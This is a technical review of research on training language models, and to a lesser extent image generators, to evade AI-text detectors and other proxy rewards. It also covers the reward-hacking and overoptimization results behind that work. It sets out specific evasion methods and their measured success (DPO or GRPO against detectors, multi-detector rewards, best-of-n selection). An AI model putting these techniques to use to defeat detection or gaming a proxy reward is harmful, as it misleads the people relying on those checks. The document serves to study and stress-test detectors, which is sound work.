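|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16 | 9.5 | 0.71 | 8.9 | 54.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 10.0 | 0.62 | 9.0 | 52.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 29.8 | 0.28 | 11.7 | 41.1% |

Against GPTZero, a commercial detector, the last reduction in β lowered AUROC from 0.14 to 0.06, but it tripled the perplexity and turned the text into nonsense. The printed sample begins as a scientific abstract about brain imaging and then shifts to British Army battalions in Singapore. This is the same drift as in the worked example, but the penalty weights are not comparable. DPO never uses the size of a detector's score, so a β of 0.05 means something different in DPO than in the worked example. Its effect also depends on the detector, since the same β did much less damage to the generator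 trained against the other one.

The GPTZero figures differ from another result in the paper, where a generator trained against GPTZero with the same perplexity of 9.5 has an AUROC of 0.57, exactly the same as the original model. Nicks and colleagues don't explain the difference. The direction of the β comparison is believable, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures.

Perplexity on human text is also a weak check on what a generator writes. A generator could decide at the start of each text whether to write nonsense, do so three times out of four, and otherwise write exactly as the original model does. It would still give any human text about a quarter of the probability that the original model gave it. Over 120 tokens, that factor of four raises perplexity by about 1%, from 8.7 to 8.8, so the generator would easily stay within the budget. Real damage tends not to be separated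 so cleanly from normal writing, and the perplexity of 29.8 shows that this check does catch a bad enough case.

The loss of quality within the budget was modest, though the judgements were mixed. GPT-4 slightly preferred the trained generator at the two higher values of β. For a generator trained against Originality, the strongest of the commercial detectors, hired judges compared 182 pairs of texts, with two judges per pair. They preferred the original model's text 61% of the time, a statistically significant difference, but the two judges disagreed on 40% of the pairs.

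### Beating one detector and beating the others

Nicks and colleagues then tested each trained generator against the other detectors. The generators that best evaded the detector they were trained against were the worst at evading the others.

| Trained against | Own detector's AUROC, before → after | Median AUROC across the group, after |
|---|---|---|
| Winston | 0.53 → 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Log probability | 0.69 → 0.32 | 0.74 |
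| DetectGPT | 0.81 → 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Log rank | 0.75 → 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Originality | 0.99 → 0.62 | 0.62 |
| OpenAI detector (large) | 0.84 → 0.63 | 0.65 |

The medians come from two groups of detectors. The first contains six open-source detectors, and the second contains the four commercial products and the OpenAI detector. The original model's median AUROC was 0.80 on the first group and 0.75 on the second, so the generator trained against Winston ended up slightly easier to detect overall than the original model.

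Nicks and colleagues suggest that a strong detector relies on features that any accurate detector would use, so a generator that learns to avoid them evades other detectors too. A weak detector has quirks of its own that are easy to exploit, but exploiting them doesn't help against other detectors. The explanation is plausible and fits what Awad and colleagues later found for images, where fakes trained against the detector RINE also fooled GramNet, but fakes trained against GramNet did not fool RINE. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from about ten generators and DetectGPT clearly breaks the pattern. Winston also performed close to chance before any training, so there was little detection to evade.

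Other experiments were closer to real use. Training a chat version of Llama 2 on essays lowered the OpenAI detector's AUROC from 0.83 to 0.26. Training it on general instructions and another model's answers still lowered AUROC on essays to 0.43. Another test, based on creative writing assignments, trained a different chat model against Originality in two rounds, with the second starting from the first round's generator. AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.85 to 0.71, and the true positive rate at 1% false positives fell from 89% to 32% to 23%. Most of the drop in the true positive rate came in the first round, although AUROC fell more in the second.

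Nicks and colleagues concluded that people should stop relying on detectors of AI-written text. Later work has found the same vulnerability, to widely varying degrees. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) used DPO to shift the writing style of two newer language models. The detectors it tested lost between 5 and 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the kind of text. People more easily identified text from the model that better evaded the detectors.

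### Why a proxy stops working

The general principle is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised language models against those smaller models, and tracked how the gold reward changed.

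The gold reward first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve that fitted best was

R(d) = d·(A − B·log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and A and B are constants that depend on the smaller reward model. A little calculus shows that the peak is at d = e^(A/B − 1), and the gain is back to zero when d is e times as large. So on this curve, a model that drifts about 7.4 times as far as the best point, measured in nats, has lost everything that training gained. After that it is worse than the model it started from.

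*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, even though they train no separate reward model. GPT-4's preferences for the generators trained against the OpenAI detector roughly follow this shape. They rise from 50% for the original model to 54.6%, then fall to 52.1% and 41.1% as the penalty weakens. However, three trained generators are too few to fit a curve.

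Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty. At a given divergence, a stronger penalty raised the smaller reward model's score but did not measurably improve the gold reward. This had a similar effect to stopping training early. They warn that the result could depend on their training settings. If it holds for detectors, the penalty sets how far along the curve a generator goes, and choosing β well requires a measure of realism separate from the reward.

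They attribute the damage to two mechanisms. In the first, the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and optimisation partly selects for the noise. If the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the true reward keeps rising, but only half as fast as the proxy. In the second, optimisation pushes samples outside the range on which the reward model was trained, where its score no longer tracks the true reward. They think this second mechanism explains most of the decline. It is also the main concern with a detector, which has usually been trained on ordinary human and AI-written text, because nothing in that training makes its scores on nonsense meaningful.

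*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising its average can never lower the average true reward. When the generator can take any distribution over outputs, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant or, as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem, if the two are equivalent.

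In the worked example, suppose the true reward is 1 for realistic evasive outputs and 0 for everything else. Moving 1% of the probability from these outputs to nonsense raises the average detector reward by 0.004 and lowers the average true reward by 0.01. More generally, whenever two rewards rank a pair of outputs in opposite orders, some small change to the generator raises the average of one reward and lowers the average of the other.

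With a finite list of generators, non-trivial safe proxies exist. The detector's reward correctly ranks the reference model, the generator at β = 1 and the generator at β = 0.1 by usefulness, but adding the generator at β = 0.05 makes the ranking wrong. The theorem therefore allows training against a detector to go well, but the reward can't guarantee that it will.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a result as reward hacking only when the true reward falls below that of the reference model. At β = 0.05 the generator is still useful 25% of the time, against 10% for the reference model, so it doesn't meet this definition. It would do so only below a β of about 0.044. A tester might reasonably want a stricter definition that also counts the drop in the useful share from 92% to 25%.

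### When a KL penalty fails completely

All of this assumes that a generator cannot get a very high average reward without diverging far from the reference model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail when the errors in a reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not exponentially rare. Some generators then get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence, and are no better than the reference model by the true measure.

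Suppose one output in a million earns a reward of 10,000 by mistake and the rest earn about zero. A generator that produces it once in 1,000 samples has an average reward of 10, and its divergence from the original generator is only 0.006 nats. No reasonable penalty weight β would prevent this shift. The other 999 samples in 1,000 are as good as before, so training has raised the average reward without improving the samples.

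This can't happen when the reward is a detector's score between 0 and 1. If that rare output can earn at most 1, the generator must produce it half the time to raise the average reward by 0.5, and the divergence is then about 6.2 nats. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. The ordinary case can still occur, as in the worked example, where training on a reward that never exceeded 1 led to 75% nonsense.

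Not every detector's score is bounded. The log probability detector in the Nicks experiment flags text that the original language model finds likely. Suppose the reward is the negative log probability of the whole text under the reference model, with no ceiling. The formula for the optimum then becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 − 1/β).

At β = 1 the exponent is zero, so all possible texts are equally likely, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Below 1, the optimum gives the most probability to the texts that are least likely under the reference model. The KL penalty does not prevent this, because the detector scores text as human solely by how unlikely it is under the reference model.

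If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite, that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. They tested two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed. Yet Gao and colleagues had seen the true reward fall, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors are not independent of quality in practice. Independence seems unlikely to me for detectors, because whatever makes a text bizarre can also make the detector misjudge it.

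*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) tested the heavy-tailed case by changing the distribution of a reward model's scores. Under a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then fell as the proxy reward increased. A penalty based on Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large increases in probability, kept the two rewards more closely aligned. The Rényi penalty may be worth trying with detectors that return unbounded scores.

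### How much divergence is worth allowing

The most recent scaling law adds the amount of data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model a reward that someone has learned from M comparisons between outputs, and a generator that may diverge by at most K nats. The gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Once the divergence K exceeds log M, increasing it further brings no gain, because the data contain no more information about which outputs are better. The predicted dependence on M fitted well in tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, although for the smallest of the three reward models, growth proportional to log M fitted equally well. Either way, the gain grows slowly with M. If it is proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

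This result is hard to use for setting the penalty in a detector test because there is no obvious value for M. The comparisons in the theory are about the true goal. A detector's training data can teach it to separate human from AI-written text, but they usually include no judgements about which evasive samples are realistic. The theory predicts that the useful share will rise and then fall as the penalty weakens, but not where the peak will be or what the bad samples will look like.

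The test of the theory used 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference model, reweighted with the exponential formula, instead of a trained generator. This reweighting approximates the optimum for any penalty weight β. A tester could do the same with a detector's scores and read the samples with the most weight before training a generator. This preview can miss rare outputs. If nonsense makes up one output in 10,000, there is a 44% chance that 8,192 samples contain none of it, and the preview would then show no problem at any β.

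## Text that passes a detector and reads worse

Several groups have trained language models to evade detectors of AI-written text, then examined the text as well as the detection rate. The detection rate nearly always falls steeply, and the writing usually gets worse. How much worse depends on the rest of the reward, how far training went, and how many attempts the generator gets at each text. The last factor is easy to overlook because it involves no training.

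### Tweets and a list of rules

In *How well can machine-generated texts be identified*, an early study from a 2024 conference, Schneider, Steuber and colleagues fine-tuned language models on real tweets and trained a classifier for each model to tell its tweets from human ones. The classifiers had F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.95. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged tweets that are machine-written and the share of machine-written tweets that are flagged.) The researchers then used each classifier's output as a reward for its language model, and the F1 scores fell to between 0.004 and 0.146.

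With the classifier's output as the only reward, the results were much worse, and some tweets were little more than strings of unrelated words. So Schneider and colleagues read the logs of their trial runs and wrote rules against what they saw going wrong, eleven in all. One rule limits repeated words, another limits emojis, and another uses a separate model to judge whether the sentence is grammatical. A tweet that breaks a rule gets a negative score from it. The reward is

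r = the classifier's score for human-likeness, if the tweet breaks no rule;
r = the lowest rule score, otherwise.

This is a reward gate, so a human-looking score earns nothing until the tweet has passed every rule.

A list like this covers only the failures someone has already noticed, and its limits are hard to set. The grammar rule required a score of at least 40%, and Schneider and colleagues found that if they set such limits too high, the generator never earned a reward and learned nothing. For their largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters, they lowered the limit to 30%. That model ended with the lowest F1 score of the four, 0.004, and they report that its language was worse. They measure quality only by the rules themselves, so it is hard to know how good the other models' tweets were.

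### AuthorMist

David and Gervais (2025), in *AuthorMist*, trained a three-billion-parameter model to rewrite AI-written text, with one minus the detector's score as its reward. They used no rules and no term for meaning, and only a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) kept the model near the reference model during training. They trained six versions, each against one detector, and tested all of them against all six detectors on 300 news summaries.

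| Trained against | Evasion of that detector, before → after | That detector's AUROC, before → after | Mean evasion of all six detectors, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 4% → 92% | 1.00 → 0.79 | 73% |
| OpenAI detector | 100% → 96% | 0.62 → 0.77 | 32% |
| Hello SimpleAI | 50% → 98% | 0.59 → 0.09 | 41% |
| Sapling | 2% → 98% | 0.98 → 0.12 | 71% |
| Originality | 0% → 94% | 1.00 → 0.80 | 95% |
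| Winston | 33% → 100% | 0.95 → 0.39 | 84% |

The "after" figures are less impressive when compared with the "before" figures. The OpenAI detector already missed all the unaltered AI texts, and training against it made the texts slightly easier for it to recognise. The unaltered texts evaded the six detectors 31.5% of the time on average, so the 32% in the last column is essentially no gain.

GPTZero and Originality each miss more than 90% of the rewrites at their usual thresholds, but their AUROCs are about 0.8, so a lower threshold would catch more of the rewrites. David and Gervais didn't fix the false positive rate, so their evasion rates can't show how many false accusations a lower threshold would cause.

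The version trained against Originality evaded the other detectors best, which fits the pattern Nicks and colleagues found with strong detectors. But the system rewrites each passage eight times and keeps the rewrite with the lowest average detector score, and David and Gervais don't specify which detectors go into the average. If the average included the test detectors, some of the apparent transfer came from using those detectors to choose the rewrite.

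David and Gervais report that the rewrites keep the original meaning, because the median embedding similarity was above 0.94 for all six versions. They also mention occasional changes of meaning, mostly in technical text. Median perplexity was about 50 to 75 for the human texts and 25 to 40 for the original AI texts, while rewrites from two of the six versions reached 300 to 400. David and Gervais describe the increase as a move toward human writing, which seems fair for the version trained against Winston, but 300 to 400 is well above the human medians.

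### StealthRL's detection rates

StealthRL, Ranganath and Ramesh's generator, had two safeguards that AuthorMist lacked. Its reward combined two detectors, to discourage the generator from exploiting the quirks of one, and included the small similarity term. Ranganath and Ramesh kept two other detectors out of the reward for testing. The table gives each detector's true positive rate at 1% false positives.

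| Detector | In the reward? | Original AI text | Plain paraphrase | StealthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa classifier | yes | 0.203 | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | yes | 0.388 | 0.148 | 0.002 |
| Binoculars | no | 0.367 | 0.158 | 0.002 |
| MAGE | no | 0.843 | 0.720 | 0.089 |
| Mean | | 0.450 | 0.284 | 0.024 |

Evasion transferred completely to Binoculars, but Binoculars is similar to Fast-DetectGPT, one of the detectors in the reward. Both score text by how predictable it is to a language model, so a generator that learns to write unpredictably will defeat both.

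The MAGE detector is a more demanding test. It was released with the benchmark that supplied the test texts, which gives it an advantage, and it was the only one of the four detectors that caught most of the original AI texts. It held up best, but at a 5% false positive rate it caught 27% of the rewrites, against 93% of the originals. Its AUROC stayed at 0.891.

Ordinary paraphrasing, with no reward training, accounts for about 40% of the fall in the mean. Ranganath and Ramesh ran the trained generator two more times with different random seeds, and the mean stayed between 0.024 and 0.025, so the result doesn't depend on lucky sampling. Because all three runs used the same trained generator, they don't show whether a second training run would give the same result.

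### What happened to the meaning

Ranganath and Ramesh measured the quality of the rewrites in several ways, only one of which, embedding similarity, had been part of the reward. The table compares StealthRL with three alternatives: a plain paraphrase, a search that keeps the best of four paraphrases, and the published AuthorMist generator.

| | Plain paraphrase | Best of four | AuthorMist | StealthRL |
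|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean detection rate | 0.284 | 0.217 | 0.203 | 0.024 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.974 | 0.973 | 0.958 | 0.901 |
| BERTScore | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.902 | 0.868 |
| Two-way entailment | 0.967 | 0.965 | 0.829 | 0.316 |
| Perplexity (original text: 26.7) | 24.6 | 28.3 | 18.9 | 148.7 |
| Judged writing quality, out of 5 | 3.78 | 3.77 | 3.15 | 2.51 |
| Judged meaning, out of 5 | 4.06 | 4.02 | 3.70 | 2.64 |

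BERTScore matches the words of two texts by their embeddings and averages how well they match. Two-way entailment uses a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another. Ranganath and Ramesh ran the classifier in both directions between the original and the rewrite and kept the lower probability.

For the last two rows, GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, scored 500 rewrites per method without being told which method had produced them. StealthRL's averages fall between 2 and 3 for both writing and meaning. For writing, 2 means that unnatural phrasing often distracts the reader, and 3 means that the text is understandable but stiff. For meaning, 2 means that the text keeps the topic but loses most of the meaning, and 3 means that important details differ.

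Each measure could be misleading on its own, and no people rated the texts. The judge was instructed to penalise signs of detector evasion when scoring the writing, which may have lowered StealthRL's score. The entailment classifier was trained on pairs of sentences in ordinary English, so it may be less accurate on strange prose. But the judge also found a large loss of meaning, even though it was instructed to score meaning generously, so the two methods support each other.

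The six rewrites that Ranganath and Ramesh print in the paper give little sign of the fall in quality. All are fluent, which is not what one would expect from typical samples of a generator that averages 2.5. Every StealthRL rewrite also passed the automatic check they call "valid".

### Why the similarity score barely moved

Similarity fell by 7% compared with the plain paraphrase, while two-way entailment fell by two-thirds. The evidence mostly suggests that similarity fell less because this score is hard to lower, rather than because the reward preserved only what it measured.

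AuthorMist's reward had no similarity term, yet David and Gervais measured median similarity above 0.94. In Ranganath and Ramesh's sweep of reward weights, adding a similarity term did not raise similarity. StealthRL's reward did not include BERTScore, which fell only from 0.926 to 0.868. So only the two embedding-based measures stayed high, whether or not training rewarded them.

An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists. Suppose the original reads "The council rejected the bridge because of its cost" and the rewrite reads "The council discussed the cost of the bridge". Both are about a council, a bridge and a cost, so their embeddings will be close. The first sentence more or less implies the second, but the second doesn't imply that the council rejected anything. Two-way entailment, which takes the lower of the scores in the two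 directions, would therefore be near zero.

A loss of detail like this barely lowers the generator's similarity reward. Even a strict minimum similarity would not have helped much. The best-of-four search rejected candidates with a similarity below 0.90 wherever it could, and StealthRL's rewrites averaged just above that limit even though their two-way entailment was 0.316.

One result does suggest that the similarity term mattered. When choosing their final settings, Ranganath and Ramesh compared two generators on a smaller set of 1,000 human and 1,000 AI texts. The generator trained with the term had a similarity of 0.973 and a judged quality of 4.10, compared with 0.909 and 1.63 for the one trained without it. But the comparison includes only one run without the term, and its result contradicts the earlier sweep. The final generator was also trained with the term, yet its similarity in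 the full test was no better than that of the run without it.

The reward didn't include perplexity, but training against Fast-DetectGPT raises it fairly directly because that detector flags text whose words are unusually predictable. The increase from 27 to 149 is therefore how the rewrites evade two of the detectors, and it is also a sign of damage. Perplexity alone is a poor measure of quality. In the same test, AuthorMist's rewrites had lower perplexity than the original texts, yet the judge rated their writing well below that of a plain paraphrase.

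### An earlier stopping point

The study's most useful result for a tester comes from the smaller evaluation, which used the same reward weights as the full test but only three of the detectors. The full-test detection rates below are averages over the same three, so the two evaluations can be compared.

| | Mean detection rate, three detectors | Similarity | Perplexity | Judged writing quality |
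|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller evaluation | 0.050 | 0.973 | 31.7 | 4.10 |
| Full test | 0.002 | 0.901 | 148.7 | 2.51 |

Ranganath and Ramesh caution that the two evaluations aren't directly comparable. Different test texts could explain a small gap but are unlikely to explain this one. Another small test, which varied the number of rewrites per text, matched the full test, with similarity of about 0.90 and an evasion rate of at least 0.997. The generator in the full test was most likely different from the one in the smaller evaluation, perhaps because it had trained for longer.

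If so, only the early gains in evasion were worth the loss of quality. The three detectors caught about 32% of the original AI texts in the full test. The gentler generator reduced this to 5%, and the judge rated its text as highly as a good paraphrase. Going from 5% to 0.2% then lowered judged quality by about a point and a half. This is the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues' curve predicts, and a tester who wants realistic failures should prefer the gentler generator even though its evasion rate is lower.

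Studies using DPO report similar results. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* reports that a short training run on about 7,000 samples substantially lowered detection while the text remained grammatical and coherent. *MASH* (2026) trains a model in several stages and tests what each contributes. The stage that trains against the detector greatly increased evasion but often made the text less fluent.

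### SHADE

Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026), in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, built their generator for the Voight-Kampff competition. Entrants submit machine-written texts, and detectors that the entrants have never seen try to recognise them. Tommasel and Rodriguez therefore had to train against a surrogate detector, which copied the design of a top detector from the 2025 competition but used a smaller language model. The surrogate's F1 score was 99% on its own validation data.

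SHADE trains a three-billion-parameter model using GRPO. The reward is one minus the surrogate detector's score and includes no term for meaning or fluency. The researchers compared full fine-tuning, which can change every parameter, with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters alone. They also varied the KL penalty weight β.

| | Texts passing the surrogate | Average words | Distinct words ÷ all words | Repeated word pairs |
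|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 of 66 | 551 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Full, β = 0.05 | 65 of 66 | 374 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Full, β = 0.10 | 53 of 66 | 434 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| LoRA, β = 0 | 53 of 66 | 559 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| LoRA, β = 0.05 | 6 of 66 | 554 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| LoRA, β = 0.10 | 0 of 66 | 557 | 0.47 | 0.14 |

With full fine-tuning and no penalty, the model repeatedly produced the same token, so Tommasel and Rodriguez left that run out of their results. This is close to the end point in Barnett's proof, where a generator facing a fixed detector always produces the same high-scoring output. At β = 0.5 and above, the penalty dominated and the model hardly learned to evade the detector, so the useful range of β was narrow.

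LoRA without a penalty didn't collapse in this way, because the add-on can change the model only so much. Adding even a small KL penalty left the model too little freedom to learn evasion.

The model that best evaded detection wrote texts a third shorter than the untrained model's, with a smaller share of distinct words, more repetition and easier sentences. The vocabulary loss is larger than it looks, because common words recur less in short texts, so shortening should have raised the share of distinct words. Repetition alone doesn't explain the evasion, since the run at β = 0.10 was much more repetitive and evaded less. Tommasel and Rodriguez conclude that the model evades by simplifying, which isn't the same as writing more like a human. They didn't have people rate the texts or measure whether the texts still did what their prompts asked.

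The 65 out of 66 result also probably comes from prompts the model was trained on. Tommasel and Rodriguez trained on the prompts of the 2024, 2025 and 2026 competitions. Galat and Rizoiu, who entered the same competition, count 66 topics across those three years in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* (2026).

### Selection among several attempts

Training accounts for only part of SHADE's 65 passes on 66 prompts, because SHADE writes up to ten texts per prompt. It submits the first one that scores below 0.2 on the surrogate or, if none does, the one with the lowest score. With a single attempt, it passed the surrogate on 39 prompts (59%). The LoRA version without a penalty passed on 20 prompts with one attempt and 53 with up to ten.

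Repeated attempts help only if the generator sometimes succeeds. The untrained model passed on one prompt, apparently with the same ten attempts. Attempts at the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If each LoRA attempt had an independent 30% chance of passing, at least one of ten would pass 97% of the time, and about 64 prompts would pass. The actual number was 53, so some prompts must have been much harder than others.

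Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats this kind of selection as an optimiser in its own right, alongside the training of a model's parameters. It can be measured on the same scale. Suppose a system draws n samples and keeps the one with the highest reward. Let u be the share of the generator's outputs that score lower than a given output, so that u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n samples then has density n·u^(n−1), and its KL divergence from the generator is

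∫ n·u^(n−1)·log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n−1)/n.

The formula gives 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 1.40 nats for n = 10, and the divergence is lower if some outputs have equal scores. Selection can't make any output more than n times as common as it was, so it is a fairly safe optimiser when it starts from the reference model.

Picking the highest-reward sample from several is less safe after training. In the worked example with three kinds of output, the optimum at β = 0.1 was 92% realistic evasive text and 5% nonsense. Nonsense has the highest reward, so it is selected whenever it appears among the ten samples, which happens 40% of the time. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it applies during training and selection happens afterwards.

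The selection rule matters as well as the number of attempts. A system that stops at the first text to pass the threshold, as SHADE does, accepts realistic and nonsensical evasive texts alike. In the example, about 5% of its output would still be nonsense, and the extra attempts would mainly replace texts that the detector catches. AuthorMist always keeps the lowest-scoring of eight outputs, which favours the most extreme text. This may partly explain why David and Gervais found perplexities of 300 to 400, while Ranganath and Ramesh, who took one output per text, measured an average of 18.9 for AuthorMist. The test texts and settings also differed.

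Research on selecting among language models' answers has found the same rise and fall as in training. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes how a reward model's score climbs as the number of candidates grows, while the share of correct answers starts to fall, "with not a single weight updated". *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a rise followed by a fall is one of four possible patterns. The true reward can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or fall first and recover later.

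The remedies take fairly little work. *Whether or Where?* uses half of a task's data to set a limit on the number of candidates and the other half to check that limit. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes the decline to candidates unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and reports that results kept improving under a more cautious selection rule as the number of candidates grew. Someone testing a detector could use the first method with a judge's quality ratings in place of correct answers. A report of an evasion rate should at least also give the rate for one attempt.

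Selecting among several rewrites adds little when training has already brought the evasion rate close to its maximum. In a small StealthRL test, raising the number of rewrites per text from one to eight increased the evasion rate only from 0.997 to 1.000.

### Detectors the generator never saw

SHADE's two entries came sixth and seventh in the competition. In the ranking that Galat and Rizoiu reproduce, where a lower score is better, the fully fine-tuned version scored 0.320 and the LoRA version 0.338, compared with 0.144 for the winner and 0.926 for the tenth entry. The gap between the two versions was large on the surrogate, where they passed on 65 and 53 prompts respectively, but almost disappeared on the unseen detectors. Tommasel and Rodriguez conclude that the model had partly learned patterns specific to the surrogate, and recommend training against several different detectors.

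StealthRL's results give that advice some support. Its two-detector reward produced far more transfer than AuthorMist's single-detector reward in the same test, although the two generators also differ in size, training data and length of training. Combining detectors did not improve the writing, since neither detector measures meaning. The test panel was also weak, as three of Ranganath and Ramesh's four open detectors caught less than 40% of unaltered AI text. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, note that most academic tests rely on open detectors like these. They included StealthRL in a comparison on two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, and found that their own rewriting method kept more of the meaning for a given amount of evasion.

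A detector of a different type can show whether evasive text has become more human or only less typical of machines. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) used DPO to train three language models against Fast-DetectGPT. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.35, and that of Binoculars fell from 0.66 to 0.34. They then tried a detector that compares writing style, using a model trained to recognise whether two texts have the same author. Its AUROC was 0.97 before the DPO training and 0.96 after. When they trained the language models against the style detector, its AUROC was still 0.96.

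Their explanation is that there is no single human style to learn, so a reward for looking less like a machine pushes the generator away from machine writing without teaching it to write like any particular author. The style detector had an advantage because it could compare each text with 100 samples of the untrained model's writing. But a detector that used the same samples to compare meaning instead of style reached only 0.67 before training and 0.66 after, so the samples alone can't account for the result.

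## Images that score well and look wrong

Most of the evidence that reward training damages text comes from automatic measures of meaning and fluency. In images, the damage is often easy to see, as extra limbs or bent objects. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compares how this damage appears under different rewards, which measure how much people would like an image and how well it matches its prompt. None of these rewards is a detector of synthetic images, so the study is direct evidence about proxy rewards but only indirect evidence about detector evasion.

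### Four rewards for one generator

The generator was Janus-Pro, an open model that comes in two sizes, with one billion and seven billion parameters. Hong and colleagues trained it with four rewards:

- HPS, a model fine-tuned on people's choices between images, which predicts which image people will like.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the things named in the prompt are in the image.
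- HPS and Grounding DINO together.
- ORM, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

Training lasted about 3,000 steps, and they tracked eight scores along the way, including the rewards themselves.

Training mostly raised the scores closest to the reward. With HPS as the reward, the preference and aesthetic scores rose while the scores for correct objects and prompt match fell, and the metrics began to collapse soon after step 1,200. With Grounding DINO or ORM, the scores for correct objects and prompt match rose, while those for preference, aesthetics and image quality fell. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier but smaller gains.

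The images changed to suit each reward. Training on HPS produced over-saturated colours and bright backgrounds, and adding Grounding DINO didn't get rid of them. For an image to score well on Grounding DINO or ORM, the named objects only have to be recognisable, and training on either produced simplified scenes built around one object.

Distorted objects appeared under all four rewards. Hong and colleagues show tennis rackets with impossible shapes, people with duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head.

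### A test on 202 pairs of images

To test whether the rewards penalise such faults, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images. The images in each pair shared a prompt, and people had judged one clean and the other distorted. A reward got one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie. The researchers tested the rewards used in training, several other published scores, and ArtifactReward, a new reward of their own.

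| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Distorted image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward (general judge) | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward (preference) | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
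| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Guessing on 202 pairs would give an accuracy between about 0.43 and 0.57 nineteen times out of twenty. HPS and DeQA are no better than guessing on this task, and MANIQA and the Aesthetic Score tend to rate the distorted image higher.

Grounding DINO and ORM fail differently, by giving both images the same score in about seven pairs out of ten. When they scored the images differently, they were right about three times in four, which is close to ArtifactReward's record. But a tie gives the generator no extra reward for avoiding distortion. In one pair, made from a prompt for shoes and a wooden chair, ORM gave both images 1.0 and Grounding DINO gave both 0.4. HPS was slightly higher for the distorted image, at 0.336 against 0.329.

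The formula for the optimum implies that a reward that scores clean and distorted images equally would leave their relative frequency the same as in the reference model. Distorted images would become more common only if distortion tends to occur with something that raises the reward, perhaps an extra copy of an object that the prompt requested.

### ArtifactReward

ArtifactReward is an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL with seven billion parameters, that answers a yes-or-no question about whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. Its score is

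R = p_no / (p_yes + p_no),

where p_yes and p_no are the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. If it gives "yes" 0.2 and "no" 0.6, the image scores 0.75.

Hong and colleagues improved the question without changing the model's parameters. They started with a one-line question and about 200 labelled images. An automatic procedure collected the images that the model got wrong, used those errors to generate criticisms of the question, and wrote new versions. It kept the versions under which the model gave the correct labels the highest probability, then repeated the process. The final question names specific faults, such as irregular lighting and blending errors, and includes an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic styles.

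This reward is a detector of distortions with its score inverted, so it has the same form as a reward for evading a detector, and training can exploit its mistakes too. It gave the distorted image the higher score in about one test pair in five. The true error rate may be higher, since Hong and colleagues don't specify whether they kept the test pairs separate from the images they used to improve the question.

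They then repeated the training runs with ArtifactReward added. The table shows averages on WISE, a public benchmark on which GPT-4o scores the images.

| Reward | Realism, 1B model | Realism, 7B model | Aesthetics, 1B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
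| Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
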